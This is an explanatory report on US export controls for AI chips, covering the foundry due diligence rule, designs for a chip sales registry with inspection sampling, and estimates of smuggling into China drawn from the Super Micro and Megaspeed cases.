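US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. But analysts put the number of chips matching the design at nearly 3 million, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025).

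Neither figure comes from a published TSMC record. Huawei's newer 910C combines two such dies, so 2 to 3 million dies would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million chips if none were lost in packaging. Particle puts Huawei's 2026 target at about 600,000 910Cs, so the dies could cover roughly two years of production at that rate.

TSMC knew the process, the die size and the number of wafers. It also had the new chip's layout and had manufactured the earlier Huawei chip, which the new one closely resembled, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. Comparing the two would probably have revealed the resemblance. TSMC could also have asked who would buy millions of AI chips from a little-known designer, although the orders may have looked smaller if, as CSIS reports, Huawei used several front companies.

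TSMC's best defence is that foundries do not normally do this kind of investigation. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledges that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse a customer's confidential design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file. But recognising that a chip resembles an earlier product is easier than calculating its performance. There is no public evidence that TSMC knew where the dies were going, but it seems to have had enough information to become suspicious.

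In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a US investigation. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of illegal sales, so a $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million in such sales. For comparison, BIS fined the American company Seagate $300 million in 2023 for shipping more than $1.1 billion of hard disk drives to Huawei. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) reported that it was unclear how or when the TSMC case would end, and no settlement appears to have become public since.

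### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS had already been telling foundries since October 2023 to investigate any order for a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But it found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and pay a packager to build it into a more powerful chip.

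In January 2025, BIS published the foundry due diligence rule. Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip a foundry or packager exports is a restricted chip for AI data centres if it was made on a 16/14nm or newer process, unless proven otherwise. This covers phone processors and many other harmless chips. BIS based the test on the manufacturing process because the foundry can verify it without trusting the customer.

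A supplier can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **The designer is one that BIS trusts.** BIS began with a list of 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Others can count as "authorized" if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or in certain countries that mostly cooperate on export controls, have no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agree to supply information for the foundry's reports.
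- **The foundry packages the chip itself.** It must do so outside China and the other embargoed countries, and state that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved packager finishes the chip.** BIS began with 24, including ASE, Amkor and Intel, and they can make the same statement about the transistor count.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. A foundry that overcomes the presumption through a trusted designer can rely on the designer's own classification. This doesn't free an AI chip from export controls, because an honest designer would classify a powerful GPU as restricted.

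Suppliers estimate the transistor count from facts they can check. For each die the calculation is

*N* = *d* × *A*

where *N* is the approximate number of transistors, *d* is the number that the process can fit into a square millimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Suppose that a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. A 200 mm² die then has about 20 billion, which is under the limit, but a package with two such dies has 40 billion, which is over it. A foundry that ships the dies to an unknown packager can't tell which of the two it is helping to make, and this is why the rule requires a statement from a trusted company that does the packaging.

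Foundries must also send BIS quarterly reports on authorized designers, with their names and addresses, the products and the quantities sold. A vetting form covers warning signs, such as a customer that overpays or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. BIS requires the reports from foundries because the few that can make these chips serve a much larger number of designers.

The reports do not cover approved designers, so they leave out Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which account for most of the world's AI chips. The rule is designed to catch impostors and does not give BIS a count of all the AI chips TSMC makes.

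It would have made Sophgo's order harder to place. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorized, so TSMC would have needed a licence or a reliable transistor count below the limit. A front company in an eligible country might still get through if it hid its Chinese owner well. The House Select Committee on China found that Chinese firms use shell companies to evade foundries' checks.

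The foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader Biden administration rule on chip exports. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July 2026 warned that this had left a loophole in the foundry rule. The next month John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to make clear that the rule was still in force (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

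In its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), the law firm Miller & Chevalier had no doubt that it was. Both views could be correct if the presumption still applied but the licence requirement that gave it force did not, at least for some destinations.

On 19 November 2026 BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the foundry rule. Foundries and packagers now need a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This immediately affects unapproved Israeli designers, since Israeli companies cannot be authorized.

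The rules for authorized designers are also due to tighten after 31 December 2026, a date BIS had already postponed from April. A designer will then count as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days.

### How US law reaches a fab in Taiwan

The United States can regulate TSMC's sales from Taiwan because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, US export law can cover an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant whose main equipment is. For example:

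1. An American company, such as Applied Materials in California, uses controlled US technology to build a machine that deposits thin films on wafers.
2. TSMC installs the machine in a fab in Taiwan, where it becomes a major component of the plant.
3. TSMC uses the machine to make a GPU die for a customer. The die never enters the United States.
4. If the chip's performance is above the US limit, it is subject to US export law as a product of that plant, and sending it to China requires a licence from BIS.

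To avoid the rule, a foundry in this position would have to do without the relevant US technology. Owning no American shares and employing no Americans would not be enough. BIS considers it extremely challenging to make chips above the limit without American tools and software. The rule once applied to fewer destinations, but the AI Diffusion Rule extended it worldwide, and BIS kept that change when it repealed most of the rest, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

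The law also applies to products much simpler than AI chips. Between 2020 and 2024, the German company Robert Bosch sold Huawei about $72.4 million of sensors and automotive software from outside the United States. The sensors were the kind found in ordinary phones and cars, but Huawei was on the US list, so Bosch needed a licence to sell it anything that the rule covered. In 2026 Bosch agreed to pay BIS a penalty of about $36 million, according to Mondaq's *Bosch Agrees To Pay $36 Million Penalty To BIS*.

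The rule covers only products that depend on the specified US technology. A fab that used only Chinese tools and no controlled American software would not be covered. Less powerful chips are also not covered unless they are going to a restricted company or use.

In practice, BIS cannot enforce US law everywhere it may apply. Chinese foundries use American tools too, so the law may cover their chips. But BIS cannot send inspectors into a Shanghai fab, as it can ask to do in Singapore. In May 2025, it warned companies outside China that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls. Bosch and TSMC have a lot to lose by ignoring BIS, but a shell company can close and reopen under another name. BIS also needs foreign governments to cooperate with its inspections, and some allies object to how far US law extends.

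The rules on renting computing capacity are the least settled. BIS used to advise that supplying this capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider does not send the customer any hardware, software or technology. Its November 2026 rule now requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s at one data centre or a group of linked data centres.

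BIS may not have the authority to do this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. If a court agreed that a new law was needed, US law would still cover the chip in a foreign data centre but might not cover the Chinese company's use of it.

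## How would a register of chip sales work?

US law can reach suppliers' records in several countries, but nobody combines those records into one list of chips and owners. In 2023 BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported AI chips were supposed to be, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a paper published that year by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Without a combined list, an inspector who counts 900 GPUs in a Malaysian data centre can't tell whether 100 are missing.

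### What it would contain

A regulator would have to decide which chips to cover. The easiest boundary is the performance limit in US export rules, since exporters already have to check their products against it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the Chip Security Act, covers only export-controlled chips designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes central processing units and network switches.

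CNAS suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips from its inspection scheme, as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. This would spare university departments the trouble of inspections. But if the exemption also covered the register, 500 front companies could each buy eight chips and collect 4,000 without any appearing in it. It would be safer for sellers to record every chip's serial number and for inspectors to skip the small buyers.

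Each chip also needs an identity that is hard to remove or copy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, relies on a serial number burned into the chip, which an inspector can read both physically and through software. A serial number may not be enough, because a smuggler could send the real chip to China and show the inspector a broken one with the same number. Attestation makes this much harder, because copying the number doesn't copy the chip's key.

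The register would then need an entry each time something important happened to the chip:

| Event | Who reports it | What they enter | How a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Packager and chip designer | Serial number, model and date | Compare with wafers and HBM used |
| Sale | Seller and buyer | Both names, the buyer's owners and the delivery address | Invoices and customs records |
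| Resale or move abroad | Old and new owners | New owner, new address and any export licence | Customs records |
| Installation | Data centre operator | Building, server and date | Site visit |
| Loss or theft | Last registered owner | Date and circumstances | Investigation if many chips are involved |
| Scrapping | Owner and repair or recycling firm | Proof of destruction | Designer's warranty records |

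The buyer and the seller should both have to confirm a sale. If only the seller had to confirm, a company that had smuggled out 200 chips could report selling them to a real cloud company that knew nothing about it. If the cloud company also had to confirm the sale, it would have good reason to refuse, since it would become responsible for 200 chips it didn't have.

Recording short rentals would overload the register, because a cloud company may rent the same GPU to several customers in a day. Cloud companies could instead keep their own rental records and produce them when a regulator asks.

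The regulator would need to read every entry, but few other people would. Someone buying used chips would only need to look up a serial number to check whether the seller is the registered owner. Foreign governments could see the entries for chips on their own territory, and the public could see national totals. Publishing more would help outside researchers spot missing chips, but it would also help Nvidia's rivals identify its customers and thieves find the hardware.

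The June 2026 text treats any violation as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind US export controls. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a company that lied about 500 GPUs worth $30,000 each could also be fined $30 million. Penalties for honest mistakes need to be much milder, or owners who discover a missing chip will not report it.

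### Who would hold it

The main proposals differ on who should be in charge. CNAS's 2023 paper would have BIS run the register. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) also relies on BIS, but would only have companies notify it of certain events. Shavit prefers an international consortium of governments. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a new international body as part of a plan for halting large training runs.

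| Proposal | Who holds the records | What they record | How someone checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | International consortium | Every data centre AI chip and its owner, including resale and damage | Monitoring of fabs, random chip inspections |
| CNAS, 2023 | BIS | Exported controlled chips, with resale, destruction and loss | Random chip inspections |
| CNAS, 2025 | BIS | Exports, re-exports and ownership transfers of controlled chips | Location software, proposed separately |
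| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | International technical body | Key chipmaking equipment and materials, factories' output and sales, then each chip's owners, location and declared use | Audits, surprise inspections, customs checks |

Shavit would start counting chips at the fabs. Fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips at 14nm or below in 2023, so inspectors could monitor the production lines, perhaps with continuous video of key machines. A chain of custody would then cover the wafers and dies, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing.

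Al Ramiah and colleagues would also track the lithography machines, specialised gases and other supplies that fabs need. They would then have factories log each batch of wafers on a tamper-proof digital ledger, possibly a blockchain. This would stop anyone from secretly changing an entry later, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making a false entry in the first place, which is the more likely problem. Their best idea for enforcement is to deny firmware updates and other support to owners who don't comply, which a cloud company might fear more than a fine.

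An international register would be more useful for overseeing AI training, and other governments would be more likely to trust it, but no organisation exists to run it. CNAS thinks BIS could collect the data under its present powers by adding a reporting requirement to export licences that it would normally approve. BIS already requires similar reports after some shipments of high-performance computers.

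The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it, would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. Only companies with an export licence or other authorisation would have to supply the information. The June 2026 version would extend that duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing, guarding or exporting the chips.

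That change would let officials combine a packager's count with a server maker's serial numbers and an operator's address. However, both versions say the department "may" keep the record, so a future administration could decide not to. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little by the time congressional leaders added it to the defence package.

### Reconciling the totals

A register would leave out any chips that nobody reported. A regulator could check for these by working out how many chips a factory's materials should have produced and comparing that number with the number registered.

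Suppose that a GPU needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM, as a Blackwell does. The other figures in this example are invented:

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | | 10,000 |
| Dies printed, at 60 per wafer | 10,000 × 60 | 600,000 |
| Usable dies, at 70% yield | 600,000 × 0.70 | 420,000 |
| GPUs the dies could make | 420,000 ÷ 2 | 210,000 |
| HBM stacks delivered | | 1,680,000 |
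| GPUs the stacks could make | 1,680,000 ÷ 8 | 210,000 |
| Finished GPUs, if packaging ruins 5% | 210,000 × 0.95 | 199,500 |
| GPUs in the register | | 185,250 |
| **Unexplained gap** | 199,500 − 185,250 | **14,250** |

The gap could come from a secret production run or an ordinary manufacturing problem. A yield of 65% would explain all of it. The foundry would then have made 390,000 usable dies, enough for 195,000 GPUs, of which 185,250 would have survived packaging.

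An inspector can check which explanation is right by counting the unused HBM stacks in the storeroom. If the packager attempted only 195,000 GPUs, it used 1,560,000 stacks and should have 120,000 left. If they aren't there, the low-yield explanation is probably false.

Real accounts would be messier than this example. Each percentage point of error in the yield changes the expected output here by 2,850 GPUs, so a regulator would need test results for individual wafers, not just a company's average. Some dies and memory stacks would still be in storage at the end of the period. Annual totals would be easier to reconcile than quarterly ones because a wafer can take months to become a finished GPU. Some memory would go into other products, so the HBM makers and packagers would have to report where each type went.

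Even a rough register might have exposed the Sophgo order, because a regulator comparing foundry and packaging records would have found dies with no matching registered chips.

The Chip Security Act would make this kind of check difficult because it does not apply to chips in the United States. Officials could not tell a secretly diverted GPU from one sold in Texas unless they also knew how many had stayed in the country. Suppliers could fill this gap by reporting a domestic total, without naming any American customer.

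### Inspecting a sample

Reconciliation reveals chips that never entered the register. Finding false entries requires someone to look at the chips, and here a small random sample is surprisingly powerful. If a fraction *q* of the entries is false and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the probability of finding at least one false entry is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 2% of entries are false, 150 inspections give

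*P* = 1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 1 − 0.048 ≈ 0.95.

Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and would find three on average. 150 inspections work about as well for a register of 10 million chips as for one of 100,000. But 2% of 10 million is 200,000 chips, far more than a regulator could overlook.

CNAS therefore starts from the number of missing chips that would matter. To find out with 90% confidence whether smugglers had taken 10,000 chips from a stock of 1 million, its formula gives

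*n* = ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 10,000/1,000,000) ≈ 229.

Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. If the register held 10 million chips, 10,000 chips would be 0.1% of the stock, so BIS would need about ten times as many inspections.

These figures apply only if inspectors choose individual chips at random. Visiting ten data centres and checking 15 chips at each would be cheaper, but much less effective if the false entries are concentrated in a few places. Suppose that every site has the same number of registered chips, and that 2% of sites have none of those chips while the rest have all of them. Ten visits would then have only an 18% chance of including a site with missing chips, however many chips the inspectors checked at each site.

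Random checks also rarely catch small smugglers. If inspectors checked one in every 2,000 chips each year, a company with eight missing chips would have about a 0.4% chance per year of having to produce one of them. Sampling can show that smuggling is widespread without identifying most smugglers.

Overseeing AI training would require far more inspections than enforcing export controls. Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. About 1,300 such chips could complete the run in a month. To have a 90% chance of detecting the run within 30 days, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year and read a log of each chip's activity. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people.

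CNAS proposes that owners post the selected chips to one of about 30 US commercial offices at short notice. Staff would scan the serial number, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. A chip already smuggled into China or Russia would be hard to bring back in time for inspection.

Removing chips to inspect them elsewhere was more practical with the hardware of 2023 than it is now. Many Blackwell GPUs work in racks of 72, and removing one would interrupt others. On-site visits avoid that problem but cost more. Remote video is cheaper, but an owner could stage the tour or even generate the video with AI, as Avellar warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

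### Where the records would fail

Scrapping may be the easiest event to fake. CNAS estimates that about 5% of AI chips in busy data centres fail each year, and argues from this that inspections would add little to the number of chips operators already replace. But smugglers could also report working chips as failed. At that rate, owners of 1 million registered chips would report about 50,000 failures a year, and if one in five reports were false, 10,000 working chips would disappear from the register. The obvious remedy is to make owners return dead chips to the designer, which has its own reasons to check warranty claims.

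Resale creates a similar problem. A register works for cars partly because drivers want number plates and insurance. An honest cloud company would likewise want proof that its used GPUs were legal, but a buyer in China who knows the chips are smuggled has no reason to check the register.

A shell company can file accurate entries in the register until it disappears. Erich Grunewald, a co-author of CNAS's 2023 paper, told Transformer for its article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia. They then relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company vanishes.

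Random inspections are probably too slow to catch short-lived shell companies. If a shell company registered 2,000 chips and closed after three months, there would be only about a 22% chance, at CNAS's inspection rate, that anyone had asked to see one of its chips. Shavit's rule that the last holder is responsible would not help either, because the company would no longer exist.

It would make more sense to hold the seller responsible until someone confirms that the chips have been installed. Nvidia has moved in this direction by promising to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Avellar also recommends searching corporate filings for hidden owners before a sale. The search would have to be repeated whenever a customer changed hands.

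CNAS estimated that about 1 million controlled chips were outside the United States in 2023, and there must be many more now. To register chips already sold, Nvidia and the server makers could list the original buyers, and a regulator could ask those buyers to declare what they still had. Some buyers would have closed, and others would have reasons not to reply.

This problem would shrink over time but not disappear. If quarterly shipments of AI computing power kept quadrupling about every 18 months, chips sold before the register began would make up only about a quarter of the world's AI computing power 18 months later. That would still be enough to train many leading models, and the better-hidden clusters would presumably contain a lot of old chips.

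**Commercial secrecy.** A foundry's yields show rivals how good its process is, and a cloud company's orders reveal how fast it plans to expand. TSMC might reasonably worry about sending the yields of every customer's chips to a government that owns part of Intel, its competitor. The June 2026 text requires the Commerce Department to consult companies about sharing information securely and to allow for other countries' privacy and data laws. An independent auditor could reduce the risk by receiving the wafer data and sending the regulator only the number of usable dies.

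CNAS's 2023 paper estimates that a full register and inspection programme would cost about $11 million a year, which would pay for 33 employees and up to 30,000 inspections. The estimate includes postage, scanners and replacement chips, but not the investigations that would follow when an owner couldn't show inspectors a chip. These investigations could easily cost more than the inspections, since a single case such as Megaspeed can take years.

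BIS has little money for enforcement. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was about $55 million. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the whole bureau for the 2027 fiscal year, up from $191 million in 2025. Avellar doubts that even this would be enough and suggests that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the checking. No such system exists yet, and auditors paid by the companies they inspect would have a reason to be lenient.

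### Nuclear material accounting

The closest working precedent is the system that keeps track of uranium and plutonium. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree to account for their nuclear material. Each government keeps records and sends reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check them. Relatively few plants enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, so inspectors can concentrate on those.

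The basic calculation resembles the one for dies and memory:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Because of measurement errors, nuclear material accounts rarely balance exactly. In 2003 Japan announced that its Tokai reprocessing plant was short 206 kg of plutonium, about 3% of the amount it had handled in 25 years of operation. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg may be enough for a bomb. Japanese officials blamed measurement and calculation errors and later reduced the figure, and nobody found evidence of theft.

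Shavit credits the system with helping to limit nuclear weapons to nine countries while many more use nuclear power. Alliances and the difficulty of building a bomb surely helped too. The system has also had important failures. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were checking the material it had declared. In North Korea the accounting worked in 1992, when inspectors found that the country's plutonium declaration did not match their samples, but enforcement failed. North Korea refused further access, later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

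Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them exactly. They also become outdated, whereas plutonium remains dangerous for thousands of years. But factories make millions of AI chips a year for commercial customers, and a smuggler can carry them through an airport without setting off a radiation detector. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021, slightly more than Shavit's scheme would need, and they monitored far fewer sites.

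The treaty also does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept full inspections. Two of them, the United States and China, are the countries whose AI chips a global register would most need to cover.

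## How many chips have sellers' records lost track of?

Without a register, researchers have to use indictments, press investigations and trade records to estimate how many AI chips are missing. The most detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI computing power. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

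The estimate counts only chips that entered China, so it leaves out those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It is based on cases involving Nvidia's chips, so the TSMC dies that Huawei obtained are a separate loss.

### How Epoch AI made the estimate

Epoch AI estimated both how many smuggled chips left the legal supply chain outside China and how many reached users inside China.

For the first end, it listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two companies, the American server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of these. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. On the other hand, the list leaves out any smuggling that nobody noticed. Epoch AI therefore adjusts the total down and then up. A simplified version, using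 the middle of each range, goes like this:

1. Count between half and all of the alleged Super Micro chips, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints, plus about 30,000 from smaller cases, come to roughly 191,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Multiply by 0.8, because some reports will be wrong or exaggerated. This leaves about 153,000.
3. Divide by 0.25, on the assumption that only a quarter of diversion comes to light. This gives about 610,000.

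Epoch AI's own simulation draws each uncertain number at random, over and over, and gives a median of about 530,000 for this end.

The third step matters most. The simplified answer would be 1.5 million chips with a detection rate of 10%, and 191,000 with a rate of 80%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI drew partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and argued that investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a note gives 10% to 60%.

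For the second end, Epoch AI looked at the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal, so vendors can seek customers openly and journalists can find them. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were active online, and spoke to 25 of them. Epoch AI followed the method of an earlier CNAS study and multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips each. At those rates, 75 vendors would sell between about 15,000 and 900,000 chips a year. After adjusting for chips that bypass the vendors, Epoch AI got a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for this end.

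Epoch AI then averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the final range, which is only justified if the two methods have different errors. They probably share some errors, because both depend on what reporters uncovered.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending the CNAS figures, and Epoch AI's resale model also builds on CNAS. US officials believe smugglers have moved more than 115,000 restricted processors into China, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Epoch AI's median, counted in chips instead of computing power, is about 466,000. The smuggling allegations are better supported than the totals extrapolated from them, so it is safer to say only that smugglers moved a great many chips.

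### Why Nvidia's figure is so much smaller

Nvidia says the diversion shown in court cases comes to less than half of one per cent of its products. This does not contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because the two figures have different numerators and denominators.

Nvidia's figure counts only smuggling that has come out in court, as a share of Nvidia's own products. Epoch AI's estimate also includes smuggling found by press investigations and an allowance for undetected smuggling. Its median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which includes Google's TPUs and other rivals' chips. If Nvidia supplied about 60% of that computing power, as its recent share of shipments suggests, the median would be about 5% of what Nvidia supplied.

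The result of a rough calculation depends on the choice of numerator. Nvidia's data centre revenue from early 2024 to October 2025 was about $246 billion.

| What counts as diverted | Amount | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China, plus a Texas case | $510 million + $160 million | 0.3% of revenue |
| All the servers in the Super Micro indictment, plus the Texas case | $2.5 billion + $160 million | 1.1% of revenue |
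| Epoch AI's median | 660,000 H100-equivalents | About 5% of computing power |
| Epoch AI's full range | 290,000 to 1.6 million | About 2% to 12% of computing power |

The first two rows are slightly too high because a server's price includes parts that Nvidia didn't make. Even so, the first row shows that counting only the best-documented shipments easily gives a figure below half a per cent.

A figure based on court cases also rises when prosecutors pursue more cases, even if smuggling stays the same. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business Today. Engadget reported that in one recent case, prosecutors accused a man of smuggling servers containing $300 million worth of AI chips. Nvidia's figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many chips are missing.

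### Super Micro: a real buyer and a false destination

In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and accused him of masterminding a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, according to Fortune (2026). They also charged two other people. The defendants allegedly arranged for Super Micro to sell servers containing Nvidia chips to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. Bloomberg identified the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company supposedly building AI data centres in Thailand.

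Super Micro's sales records would have shown a real customer that placed orders and paid for them. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that this customer, an alleged front company, provided one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. If the indictment is right, the records were wrong about where the servers would go.

The amount that reached China is less certain than the headline figure. The indictment specifically says that $510 million worth of servers arrived there, in shipments during April and May 2025. It also says that the buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it bought and that most of the servers went to China, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

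The defendants allegedly hid the gap from inspectors by showing them non-working dummy servers with labels from the real ones. The inspection record could then match the sales record even though the real machines were elsewhere.

A simpler check, comparing the chips' power needs with the available data centre capacity, might have worked better. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. Eight H100s need 10.2 kilowatts, so 80,000 chips would draw about 102 megawatts at that rate, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in total. US officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON had nowhere to put so many servers. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that start-ups can use the servers to raise money for data centre space.

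That answer is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia had said about its own controls. On a call in spring 2025, four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a researcher at CSIS, that the company checked whether customers had enough power to run the chips they bought. Allen described the call to the New York Times, whose investigation appeared in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Super Micro made the sale, so each company may have expected the other to check.

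BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the buyer well before the arrests and the indictment that made the allegations public. Super Micro said the alleged conduct broke its policies and evaded its controls. It removed Liaw from its board and appointed an acting chief compliance officer, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*.

A smaller case in Taiwan raises a different problem with inspections. In August 2026, prosecutors charged nine people over a scheme that allegedly sent 74 Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips to China. Taiwan's coast guard seized another 56 servers before they could leave. Prosecutors call one defendant, an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang, the "core figure" in the network. According to Notebookcheck, he allegedly told Nvidia executives that an inspection was complete, which let the order go ahead. Nvidia said its investigation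 found no sign that Chang knew about the alleged diversion, as NDTV Profit reported in *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*.

Whatever the court decides about Chang, salespeople were the wrong people to check on buyers. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them and to accept in-person inspections. But Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*.

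### Megaspeed: 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 found

Megaspeed had a much closer relationship with Nvidia. It joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme in 2023, which gave it priority access to new chips. From then until November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, more than a third of those imported.

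The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled, since some may have been in storage. Epoch AI considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a partial explanation in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said that servers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and that Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments. He told the senators that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

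This makes an earlier claim by Huang about Megaspeed less reassuring. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, he said in autumn 2026 that Nvidia had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". Even a perfect count of deployed chips would leave out any that Megaspeed received but never deployed, which are the ones in question.

Nvidia's June 2025 block did not stop the supply. More than $800 million of Nvidia hardware, mostly Blackwell, reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to shipping records described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, which summarises the New York Times' findings. Nvidia has not explained these shipments. Other companies also sell servers with Nvidia chips, and another seller might not have known about the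 block, because Nvidia only disclosed it publicly in November 2026. The US government added Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to a trade blacklist that month.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, according to press reports in 2025. The reports said US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

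In December 2026 the New York Times used Chinese corporate filings to trace nearly 400 servers to three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui that have ties to Alice Huang and her family (Zhao, Wee and colleagues, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*). Super Micro and Gigabyte made the servers. Most contained H100 or H200 chips, and 28 contained Blackwell chips.

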